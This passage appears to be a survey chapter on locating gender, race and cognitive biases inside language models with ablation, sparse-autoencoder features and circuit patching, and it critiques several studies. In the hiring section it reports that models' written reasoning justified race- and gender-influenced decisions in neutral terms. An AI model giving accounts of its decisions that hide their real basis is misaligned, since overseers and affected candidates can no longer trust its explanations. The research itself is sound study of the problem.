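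StereoSet rewards indifference to gender, whatever the cause. A model that no longer distinguished women from men would have no reason to prefer the stereotypical word, so its score could move towards the ideal of 50%. StereoSet's language score might not reveal this problem, because it only checks that the model prefers meaningful words to unrelated ones, such as "fish" in Liu and colleagues' example "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". A model could pass this check every time and still use "he" to refer to somebody's sister.

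Veloso and Schütze also used DiFair, a benchmark of Wikipedia and Reddit sentences that separates those with a clue to gender from those without one. It measures the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words. The ablation reduced Llama's gap from 6.5 to 2.2 points in sentences without a clue, where a small gap is desirable, and from 45.6 to 15.3 points in sentences with a clue, where the gap reflects knowledge. Both gaps shrank by about two thirds, so the ablation had made the model's predictions about gender less certain in general. On a test made up only of neutral sentences, this would have looked like an improvement.

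### Removing features instead of neurons

Shan and Mueller (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They removed sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and report that it showed less bias and still recognized demographic groups almost as well as before.

The prompts list eight words and ask the model to attach a label to each. In the recognition tasks, the words are names and the labels are genders or races, so the answers can be right or wrong. In the bias tasks, the words come from a list of 41 professions, including nurse and engineer, and the model must assign each a gender or a race. Another task asks for the level of education each profession requires.

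For the professions, Shan and Mueller measure how far the model's labels depart from a reference distribution:

KL = sum over labels of P(label) × log [P(label) / R(label)]

P is the share of answers with a given label, and R is the reference share. For gender and race, R is the same for every label, while for education it comes from US labour statistics. A score of 0 means the answers match the reference.

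Shan and Mueller compared two main ways of choosing features. The attribution-based method estimates how much the probability of the model's answer would change if a feature were set to zero. The correlation-based method picks features whose activation rises and falls with a particular label, whether or not they affect the answer. Each method selected 100 features per layer. The researchers also tried the features that both methods chose.

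| Features chosen from | Selection | Accuracy on names | Change in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and gender | Attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | Gender of professions: −6.1% |
| Names and race | Attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | Race of professions: −34.2% |
| Names and race | Correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | Race of professions: +23.6% |
| Names and race | Both | 94.9% → 95.1% | Race of professions: +96% |
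| Professions and race | Correlation | 94.9% → 81.1% | Race of professions: +11.1% |
| Professions and education | Attribution | | Education: +75.5% |
| Professions and education | Correlation | | Education: −30.7% |

The result for race is the study's best evidence that a stereotype can be partly separated from recognition. A third of the skew disappeared, and accuracy on names fell by only two percentage points. But the improvement was uneven, with labels becoming more balanced for engineers and sheriffs and less balanced for janitors and carpenters.

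The evidence is much weaker for gender. A reduction of 6.1% leaves most of the skew in place, and nearly all professions had the same score before and after. The improvements for cook, CEO and supervisor together roughly equal the total improvement across the 41 professions.

An intervention this small might spare recognition anyway. When Veloso and Schütze switched off 10 neurons in Llama instead of 50, the expected answer on stereotypical prompts also lost about 6% of its probability, and the model still preferred the right answer on 98.9% of factual prompts. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A fair test would compare neurons and features in the same model at the same reduction in bias.

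The failures show how much the results depend on which features are removed. For education, removing the features picked by attribution made the model answer "Bachelor" too often. Before the removal, it assigned teachers a bachelor's degree in 75% of cases and a master's in 25%. Afterward, it chose a bachelor's every time. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse" because they think the model falls back on the most common label in its training data.

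The results also depended on whether the model had to write the label before or after the word. When the label came first, every ablation for race reduced accuracy on names and increased the bias. Ablations for gender still reduced bias, but most also reduced accuracy. Removing attribution-based features also made the model's output less fluent. Its perplexity, measured by a separate model, rose by 30% on average, but by only 3.4% in the successful case of names and race.

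The selected features that Shan and Mueller describe are puzzling because they respond to dates, numbers, technical terms and computer code. The model may use formal language as a sign of competence and link competence to demographic groups. A simpler possibility is that some of these features help the model follow the strict list format the prompts require.

A test on ordinary sentences partly supports the method. In Winogender, 240 sentences pair a profession with a pronoun that contradicts the stereotype. Removing the features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, and overall accuracy rose too. But removing features chosen in other ways worked nearly as well, giving about 78% to 79%, even for some selections that had not reduced gender bias in the list task, so the improvement is little help in identifying which features carry the stereotype.

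### When removing gender altogether is acceptable

Some tasks don't require separating stereotypes from knowledge, because gender should play no part in them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied such a case with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but the training data contained only male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore score perfectly by detecting gender, and the data contained no examples where that rule failed.

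SHIFT first finds the sparse autoencoder features that the classifier depends on. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the profession. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero, and can then retrain the classifier's final layer on the same one-sided data.

They built classifiers from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia they judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant, and in Gemma 43 of 46. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table lists accuracy in per cent. "Match with gender" is the accuracy the classifier would have if it were meant to predict gender, so 50 is ideal.

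| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Match with gender: Pythia | Match with gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
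| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although the repair used no examples of male nurses or female professors. Marks and colleagues could not do the same with neurons, because hardly any were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for gender, the repair worked much less well in Pythia and failed in Gemma. Those neurons also helped to identify the profession.

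SHIFT works here because the right answer never depends on gender. In word-swap terms, the classifier only has to pass an invariance test, so the researchers can remove a feature that detects women without determining whether it carries a stereotype or the meaning of "she". They didn't need to check whether the model could still choose the right pronoun for somebody's sister, and their results don't establish whether it could.

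A general language model has to pass expected-change tests as well. It needs information about gender to translate a sentence, to work out whom "she" refers to, or to continue a story about a woman. A developer could remove gender features only while the model ranks CVs, but that wouldn't work in an open conversation, where a user may mention a nurse without indicating gender and then reveal in the next sentence that the nurse is their sister.

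## Checking the finding on other wordings, models and tasks

Most of the heads and circuits described so far were found using short sentences about professions, and researchers have usually tested them on more sentences of the same kind. A component that carries a stereotype about nurses should still matter when the sentence changes. To check this, researchers can repeat the search under conditions increasingly different from the original, starting with a new sentence and ending with a realistic task such as screening job applicants. Early failures are stronger evidence against the claim than late ones. Another model may well produce the same stereotype in a different way, but if the search no longer finds a circuit after "As expected" is added to the start of the sentence, it was probably not a circuit for the bias.

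### A new sentence

Chandna and colleagues ran edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to score edges, on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They put 320 professions into two sentences, "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised", and looked for edges that affect the probability of male words. They also put 224 nationalities into "Afghan people are so" and a version that begins "As expected", and looked for edges that affect the probability of positive words.

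The most important edges hardly overlapped between the two nationality sentences, even though these sentences mean almost the same thing. The overlap was substantial between the two gender sentences, which describe opposite events. On this evidence, only the gender circuit carries over to another wording of the same task.

The gender circuit may be stable because its shared edges mostly serve to produce a word like "him". GPT-2 Small seems to continue with such a word after almost any profession. Male words were more likely than female ones after 293 of the 320 professions in the first sentence and after 291 in the second. The edges for the few professions with female continuations largely matched the rest, which fits this explanation. In GPT-2 Large, the top edge was the same for gender and nationality in every condition. This edge runs from the last MLP block to the output and probably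 matters for nearly any prediction.

Otherwise, the gender and nationality circuits shared little or nothing, and Chandna and colleagues conclude that the models handle the two biases separately. But the gender and nationality prompts also differed in sentence structure and in the words counted in the score. The overlaps in GKnow suggest that the predicted words alone can greatly affect how much two circuits overlap.

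Chandna and colleagues also describe the bias as highly localised, but their figures support this only weakly. To lower the bias score by 90%, they had to remove up to 40% of the top-ranked edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and up to 60% in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-2, they list layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 as important, which is 14 of the model's 32 layers.

### A new swap

Prama and colleagues studied "us versus them" bias, a tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". They combined 165 identities with four sentence patterns to get 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". To score bias, they took the model's most likely next words and subtracted the probability of the negative ones from that of the positive ones.

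They tried two swaps, one replacing "liberals" with the placeholder "abc" and the other replacing "We" with "They". For each swap, they kept only the 30 edges with the highest EAP scores and measured the gap between the full model's score and the circuit's. The table lists the results for "we" prompts, with the gap as a share of the full model's score in brackets.

| Model | Score of the full model | Gap with placeholder swap | Gap with pronoun swap |
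|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 (61%) | 0.181 (65%) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 (86%) | 0.219 (88%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 (81%) | 0.155 (89%) |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 (64%) | 0.185 (79%) |

The gap of 0.168 in GPT-2 Small is 61% of the baseline of 0.277. If the circuit scores lower than the full model, its 30 edges reproduce 0.109, or 39% of the score, and those in GPT-2 Large reproduce only 14%. For "they" prompts with the placeholder swap, the gaps are 69% to 85% of the baseline. Prama and colleagues write that the circuits recover a substantial portion of the bias. Recovering 39% with fewer than one edge in a thousand is notable, but most of the score still depends on other edges. The comparison also lacks a score for a circuit with no edges. If the placeholder prompt already gets positive continuations, some of the 39% may occur without the circuit.

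Prama and colleagues used the placeholder swap for the rest of the study because it gave smaller gaps. This choice is questionable because "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and "Consider yourself abc. We are so" both contain "We". Patching between them can show how the model responds to "liberals", but not how it distinguishes "we" from "they". Only the pronoun swap isolates the bias the study is named after.

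The scores are also puzzling. The paper defines a higher score as more positive continuations, yet the scores listed for "they" prompts are higher than those for "we" prompts in all four models (0.246 against 0.175 in Llama-2, for example). Unless the two rows use different signs, the next-word scores show the opposite of the supposed bias. The expected pattern does appear in 30-token continuations, where the "we" versions scored higher by 0.057 to 0.108.

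The choice of swap also affected Chandna and colleagues' results. For professions after which Llama-2 was more likely to produce female words than male ones, the circuit's score differed from the full model's by 0.84 when they replaced the profession with "xyz", and by 0.13 when they replaced it with "broadcaster".

### A new model

Individual edges have no one-to-one match between models with different numbers of layers and heads, so comparisons across models have to use something coarser, such as depth. In the study by Prama and colleagues, the important edges peak about two thirds of the way through three models: around layer 8 or 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, layer 25 of 36 in GPT-2 Large and layer 20 of 32 in Llama-2. Llama-3 has a broader pattern, with a second cluster near the end.

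The results of Chandna and colleagues are less regular. The important edges they found are in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, but some of those in GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 are in the very last layers. A statement such as "the bias is in the early layers" therefore does not carry over even between two sizes of GPT-2.

### The same model after more training

Developers keep training their models, so a finding about one version may soon be out of date. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) ran an early test of this on GPT-2 Small, using Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis. They trained some copies of the model to reduce gender bias, either by swapping gendered words in the training text or by increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. They trained other copies to detect toxic comments.

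The neurons with the largest indirect effects stayed in the first two layers, counting the embeddings as one. The most influential attention heads were in layer 0 of the original model, but in layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped text and in layer 10 after training on toxic comments. The result for the heads is more informative, because the design of the neuron experiment favours early layers.

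Training on toxic comments also reduced the total effect of the gender swap, from 2.87 to 0.12, and Jeoung and Diesner suggest that such training may itself reduce bias. But Vig and colleagues also measured 0.12 in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the retrained model may just have become bad at predicting pronouns, including after "woman". This comparison is rough, because Jeoung and Diesner used fewer sentence openings and got a much lower figure for the original model too. Their other measures gave conflicting results. Training GPT-2 on swapped text slightly improved its score on CrowS-Pairs, but on some tests of how closely the model associates names with careers or subjects, the model went from almost no bias to strong bias.

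Chandna and colleagues continued training their models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to nationality. This left the bias unchanged but shifted which edges were important for the nationality prompts. The researchers show this comparison only for nationality, so it is not evidence that gender circuits are equally unstable.

Prama and colleagues measured the change in the same experiment by comparing the top 300 edges before and after training. After training on Shakespeare, 92% of the edges for "we" prompts remained in the top 300 in GPT-2 Small, compared with only 2% in Llama-2 and about half in Llama-3. When they trained the models to reduce the bias itself, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its edges, so its behaviour could change while its list of top edges stayed almost the same.

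After the training against bias, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "we" prompts but 84% of those for "we" and "they" prompts combined, which casts doubt on the ranking. It's hard to see how a stable mechanism could produce both figures. Many edges may have similar scores, so that small changes push them in or out of the top 300. Prama and colleagues compare their overlaps with those of random sets of edges, which share less than 1%. A more useful baseline would be the overlap between the top edges found with each half of the prompts in one unchanged model. Without it, we can't tell how much of the shift comes from training and how much from noise. The same baseline would help when comparing anchoring circuits before and after instruction tuning.

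### The cost to other abilities

If the located edges affected only the bias, patching them would leave other abilities intact. Chandna and colleagues patched the top 400 to 3,000 edges, depending on the model, and tested two unrelated skills, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and finding names in a text. Patching the gender edges of GPT-2 Small lowered the bias score by 20% to 22% and the other scores by less than 3%. In Llama-2, the bias score fell by 25% to 29% and the others by 4% to 7%. In GPT-2 Large, the bias score fell by no more than 3%, while the grammar score fell by 6% to 10%.

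The nationality edges had less predictable effects. In GPT-2 Large, patching them increased the bias by 9% with one sentence and reduced it by 71% with the other.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that language tasks use some of the same components as the bias. To support this, they would need to show that patching the same number of random edges harms performance on those tasks less. Prama and colleagues ran that control. The table shows how far each score fell, in per cent, when they patched the top 1% of edges or an equal number of random ones.

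| Model | Bias: top edges | Bias: random | Grammar: top edges | Grammar: random | Common sense: top edges | Common sense: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 1.6 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 15.8 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4 | 6.3 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6 | 9.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 54.0 | 50.4 |

Patching the top-ranked edges changes the bias score two to four times as much as patching random edges, so the ranking is better than chance at finding edges that affect the score. But patching random edges damages the models' other abilities about as much. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, it does even more damage, although both kinds of patch leave the models almost useless. Prama and colleagues interpret the damage as a sign that the bias is entangled with general language processing. Their random-edge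 control suggests instead that patching any 1% of a model's edges in this way breaks the model.

The table also weakens the paper's evidence that the bias is concentrated in a few edges. In GPT-2 Small, removing the top 5% of edges lowers the EAP score by at least 90%. The researchers ranked the edges by that same score, so a steep fall is close to guaranteed. When they patched the top 5% and measured the bias itself, it fell by 5.7%.

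### Search rankings and competing pronouns

Other researchers have tested text that doesn't follow templates such as "The nurse said that". *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studies models that rank documents for a search engine. These models turn the query and each document into vectors and score the match by their dot product. For 118 queries such as "career opportunities nurse", the researchers compared documents that differed only in whether they were addressed to women, to men or to no particular gender. The score should be the same for all three, so this is an invariance test. The five models tended to score the gendered versions below the neutral one, and the female version below the male one.

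Patching traced the differences caused by the gendered words to a few attention heads, mostly in the last two layers. In one of the models, the effect was spread over more heads. The paper also reports that the signal originates in the embeddings, but this is true of any word swap.

Switching off the heads narrowed the gap between male and female versions. It did not narrow some of the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions, because the neutral document can match the query better. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", the neutral document contains the word "partner" and the gendered ones don't, so there is a good reason to rank it higher. The heads that respond to gender also match words in the document to words in the query, so removing them to make the ranking fairer could easily make it worse at finding relevant documents. Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which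 means adding a vector to the activations. At the heads, they could push the ranking towards either gender. At the embeddings, a push in either direction shrank the difference, which they concede could be noise.

In ordinary text, a stereotype also competes with other information. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short passages about two people. One passage calls a technician "they", then a customer "she", and ends with the unfinished sentence "The technician said that". The next word should be "they", the technician's pronoun. A model that repeats the latest pronoun will choose "she", and one that relies on the stereotype will choose "he".

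In six models, the researchers used distributed alignment search to look for directions that control each of these three choices. They found directions for all three, although which set worked best varied by model. The directions for the stereotype and for the technician's stated pronoun behaved almost like a single set, while those for the latest pronoun were separate. The model may therefore use the same directions for the stereotype and for what the text said about the technician, which would make it hard to remove only the stereotype.

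Trinley and colleagues then combined the three influences to predict the pronoun probabilities of ten models. The similarity between the predicted and real probabilities was 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of the behaviour, which overstates the result because high similarities are easy to reach. The stereotype alone gives 0.870 to 0.991.

Their experiments with attention heads give clearer evidence of an effect and of how much it varies between models. Switching off 11 heads in a small OLMo model cut its accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the 11 heads found by the same procedure had no more effect than switching off random ones.

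### Written reasoning and alignment training

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering might reduce bias without editing its internals. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models and four sets of questions about gender, where the right answer was always that the text doesn't say. Reasoning raised Llama-3-8B's share of right answers from 43% to 76% on one set, but on another it lowered the share from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained to reason.

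In three related models, reasoning made attention to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words more balanced. But probes could still predict from the activations whether the model would give a stereotyped answer, even in layers where attention showed little bias. Pearman and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes the bias only superficially. The probes are weak support for this, because they predict the model's own answer from activations recorded during its reasoning. They would succeed whenever those activations already encode the answer, whatever led to it. The attention result is still a useful warning, because a researcher who looked only at the attention heads might have concluded that the bias was shrinking.

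Alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm, can move two measures of the same bias in opposite directions. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. The share of biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1% when they asked the model directly whether "black" goes with words for guilt, weapons or unpleasant things, but rose from 64.1% to 91.4% when they asked it to pair words up, a test on which 50% would mean no bias.

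To explain this, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task in the smaller 8B model and patched them into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. Before alignment training, the activations favoured both answers about equally. Afterwards they favoured colour. Sun and colleagues propose that the trained model doesn't represent race as a possible meaning, so whatever normally suppresses racist answers isn't activated. When they inserted activations from the phrase "Race: black and white", biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, with the largest effect in early layers. Further training on 431 examples that treat the two words as racial brought biased pairings down to 42.4%.

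The interventions are good evidence that reading the words as racial changes the answers. The evidence for the rest of the explanation is weaker. The 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, so it lacks the contrast that Sun and colleagues wanted to explain in the 70B model. Pairing the colour black with guilt also may not be a racial bias. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned 70B model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time. They reply that an association counts as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial.

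### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from the IT sector and asked whether to interview the candidate. They changed the names to suggest a different race or gender and always included an instruction against discrimination. In this simple setting, the models showed little bias, as earlier studies had found.

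Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, including in GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. Where a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. A pronoun circuit found with the prompt "The doctor said that" would not have revealed this.

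The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either, because it justified their decisions in neutral terms even when the statistics showed that race or gender had affected them. Removing names would not solve the problem, because membership of an alumni network from a historically Black college was enough to produce a bias.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the open models. At each layer, they found a direction u for gender by subtracting the average activation on texts about one group from the average on texts about the other, with some rescaling. They did the same for race. Then they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

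new activation = old activation + (midpoint − position of old activation along u) × u

Suppose texts about men average 3 along the gender direction and texts about women average 1. The edit moves a CV at 2.8 and a CV at 1.3 to the midpoint, 2, so they no longer differ along this direction. Setting both to 0 would also make them equal, but 0 is an unusual value for either group. When the researchers tried this simpler edit, it damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

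The midpoint edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. The average acceptance rate in the unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma-2 and Mistral lost less than 0.5% and Gemma-3 lost between 1% and 3.7%. The edit worked even though its directions came from short, artificial decision scenarios, which made this a hard test of transfer. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who halved a racial bias by removing part of the activations but found that this worked poorly on other templates.

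Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a model more likely to detect when race is involved, while Karvonen and Marks did so by removing information about race from the model. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A hiring decision should be the same whatever the candidate's race, so the model can make it without that information. In the word-pairing task, the model has to detect that race might be involved before it can avoid a racist answer.

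### Checks for a localisation claim

A claim that certain components carry a bias should pass these checks before anyone relies on it:

1. The swap changes the thing the claim is about. A claim about "we" and "they" needs a swap between those words.
2. The components stay much the same under a new wording. The standard of comparison should be two halves of the original prompts, since random sets of edges are too easy to beat.
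3. A circuit found with one wording also works on the other. This matters even if the edges differ, because, as Trinley and colleagues point out, a large model may carry out one task through several distinct circuits.
4. The circuit recovers most of the full model's bias score, after subtracting what an empty circuit would score.
5. Patching the components changes the bias more than patching equally many random ones, for the same damage to other abilities.

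None of the circuit studies in this section reports all five. Chandna and colleagues found gender circuits that overlap well across wordings, but they used no random control. Prama and colleagues found circuits that do better than random edges but leave most of the score unexplained.

If further training on Shakespeare moves a circuit within the model, the original circuit may still have been real, but researchers will have to find it again in each new version. Likewise, a finding in one model is only weak evidence about another until someone repeats the search there.

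Anyone who wants to use a localisation to make a product fairer also needs a test on the real task, with realistic detail. But a successful repair on that task does not confirm the localisation, because a repair can work without one. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, so they did not need to find out which components produced the bias.

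## Why word swaps are harder to build for cognitive biases

Replacing "nurse" with "man" makes a usable experiment because it meets, or nearly meets, several conditions at once:

1. The cue is short, and the experimenter can replace it in place, so both prompts have the same number of tokens.
2. Little else in the prompt changes.
3. The experimenter knows how a good model should respond to the change.
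4. Two short answers, "he" and "she", compete at a single position.
5. The bias appears in one prediction, as a reaction to the cue.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that EAP-IG and similar methods need a partner of the same token length for every prompt. If the prompts meet this condition but not the others, an experimenter may still find components with large effects but won't know whether they carry the bias.

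Many standard tests of cognitive biases fail at least one of these conditions, which suggests the method carries over badly. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and the best way to assess it is to try building a swap for each of several biases.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the closest to the gender case, because the cue is a number that the experimenter can change without changing the rest of the prompt. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) replaced the number with a string of X's with the same number of tokens.

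The answer is harder to handle. An estimate can be any number, so no two tokens compete as "he" and "she" do unless the experimenter turns the question into multiple choice. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) measures the pull on numerical estimates with an index:

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

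Suppose a model estimates 500 after seeing the number 100, and 2,000 after seeing 10,000. The estimates differ by a factor of 4 and the numbers it saw by a factor of 100, so the index is ln 4 / ln 100, or about 0.30. It would be 0 if the number seen had no influence and 1 if the estimates rose in proportion to it. The index works well for comparing outputs, but it is harder to use in patching experiments, because most of them read a score at one position and an estimate may take several tokens to write.

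It can also be unclear whether the number in an anchoring prompt is irrelevant. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates anchoring with a prompt that mentions 130,000 people travelling on Florida's interstates and then asks how many people live in Florida. A count of travellers is weak evidence about the population, so a careful reader might give it some weight. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* deals with this by presenting the same number both as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as a figure from a reliable source. Subtracting the anchoring index for one version from the index for the other shows whether the model distinguishes evidence from noise.

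### Sunk cost

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it, when only future costs and benefits should count. A sum of money is as easy to swap as an anchor, but past spending often goes together with better or worse prospects.

A 1985 problem by the psychologists Arkes and Blumer illustrates this. Some participants read that an airline company had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect, and that the project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better plane. About 85% of them would have spent the remaining funds on finishing the project. Others read about a company that had not started such a project but could spend its last $1 million of research funds on one. Only 17% of them would have done so. But the money would finish the first company's plane and only begin the second's, so some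 of the gap could be a sensible response to that difference.

A better swap would give both prompts the same cost to finish the project, chance of success and value of the result, and change only the amount already spent. Even then, a model might infer that a project that has already used $10 million is badly managed. It would then be unclear whether the model's answer should change, whereas the right pronoun for "man" is clear.

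### Framing

In a framing effect, people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are described. The standard example is a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% preferred the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

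The obvious swap turns "200 will be saved" into "200 will die". This changes the facts, since 400 people now survive instead of 200, so a model might be right to change its choice. The equivalent statement is "400 will die", which changes the number as well as the verb, so a patch between these prompts would also carry over the difference between 200 and 400. The description of the risky programme has to change too.

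In an example of framing from Knipper and colleagues, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate, so the surgeons' records differ as well as the wording. Choosing the second surgeon is a mistake, because the first has a success rate of 89%. But a model could make this mistake by comparing 83 with 11, without any preference for positive wording. A fairer test would pair this prompt with one that describes the first surgeon's record as "89% success".

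The disease problem is easier to repair if the certain programme divides the 600 people in half. "Exactly 300 will live" and "exactly 300 will die" describe the same outcome and differ in one word. The risky programme can offer a 50% chance that all 600 will live and a 50% chance that none will live, and replacing "live" with "die" again preserves the facts. ("Exactly" rules out the reading "at least 300".)

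This swap has an advantage over the one from "nurse" to "man", because the choice of programme should stay the same, so any systematic change in it counts as bias. However, the patched components may do more than produce the bias, since some of them would distinguish "live" from "die" in any sentence.

### Option order

Models often favour an option because of its place in a list. Huang and colleagues found that three models chose the first option in 77% to 79% of a set of opinion questions, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. An experimenter can test for this by reversing the order, but then the first position holds different content in the two runs.

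The answer format also matters. Suppose the model chooses between "approve" and "reject", labelled A and B in order of appearance. Let c be its preference for approving and b its preference for whichever option comes first, both in logits and independent of each other.

| Order of options | Answer is a letter: logit of A − logit of B | Answer is a word: logit of "approve" − logit of "reject" |
|---|---|---|
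| "Approve" first | c + b | c + b |
| "Reject" first | −c + b | c − b |
| Difference between the runs | 2c | 2b |

When the model answers with a letter, comparing the two option orders cancels out the position bias b, so a patch that explains the difference between the runs traces the model's opinion about approving. The bias remains if the model answers in words, because the opinion cancels out instead. An experimenter who kept the usual letter format would therefore be studying the opinion rather than the bias.

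Small changes to the edit can matter just as much. Wu and Barez point out that if the counterfactual prompt only changes the option labels from letters to numbers, the resulting circuit mostly matches labels and does little of the reasoning needed to answer the question. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example, a sentence that names John and Mary and then says that John gives Mary a drink. Replacing the names with new ones shows where the model represents the names. Keeping the two names at the start and changing who gives the drink also shows where it represents the recipient's position.

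Using words as answers does not solve the problem of mismatched positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) labels stretches of text by their role, such as "subject", and adds up the edge scores within each stretch, so researchers can combine results from prompts of different lengths. But the stretches must appear in the same order in every prompt, so the method does not directly cover a swap that reverses them.

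### When the bias is a failure to react

Some biases allow a nearly perfect swap, but the swap doesn't change the model's output. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss the Moses illusion. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people readily answer "two", although in the Bible Noah built the Ark. Early or smaller language models often did the same. Replacing "Moses" with "Noah" changes a single name, and the experimenter knows that the answer should change. But a model that falls for the illusion answers "two" both times, which leaves nothing to trace because patching can only explain a difference between two outputs.

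Base-rate neglect has the same structure. In a study that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973, participants read short descriptions of people and estimated the probability that each was an engineer. Some had learned that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given person is an engineer should differ between the groups by a factor of

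(70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.4

whatever the description. The average estimates were 55% and 50%, so the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2.

Suppose a language model gave these estimates. The change in base rate should shift the log odds by 1.69, but shifts them by only 0.20. Patching between the two prompts can find the components responsible for the 0.20, which is the part the model gets right. The bias is the missing 1.49, which does not appear as a difference between the runs. If the model ignored the base rate completely, faithfulness could not be calculated because its denominator would be zero.

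One way around this is to use a version of the task in which the model does react. In the 1973 study, people used the base rate correctly when they had no description of the person. An experimenter could change the base rate in prompts with and without a description, and look for components that respond to the change only when there is no description. This contrast might show where information about the base rate stops influencing the answer. But adding a description changes much more than one word, so the experimenter would need further controls to rule out components that only process the extra text.

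### Overconfidence and availability

Overconfidence is a property of many answers together. A model that reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 of them right is overconfident by 20 points. A single answer can't show this, because it is either right or wrong. An experimenter could replace a famous person in a question with an obscure one and trace the drop in confidence to components inside the model. This would identify components that raise or lower confidence, but it would not explain why confidence is too high on average.

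Availability bias is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Knipper and colleagues put such an example in the prompt, where a traveller remembers a friend's story about a turbulent flight that ended in an emergency landing. The model then has to say whether flying or driving is safer. Replacing the story with one about an uneventful flight would be an ordinary swap, though a fairly long one.

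But a model might also overestimate the danger of flying because its training text contains so many reports of plane crashes. The bias would then affect every prompt about flying, with or without a story. The most direct test would be to train a second model on text with fewer such reports, which is far more expensive than changing a word. Gender stereotypes also come from training text, but an experimenter can compare "nurse" with another profession and expect the model to treat them equally. Comparing "flying" with "driving" does not work the same way, because the real risks differ.

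### Whether better controls solve the problem

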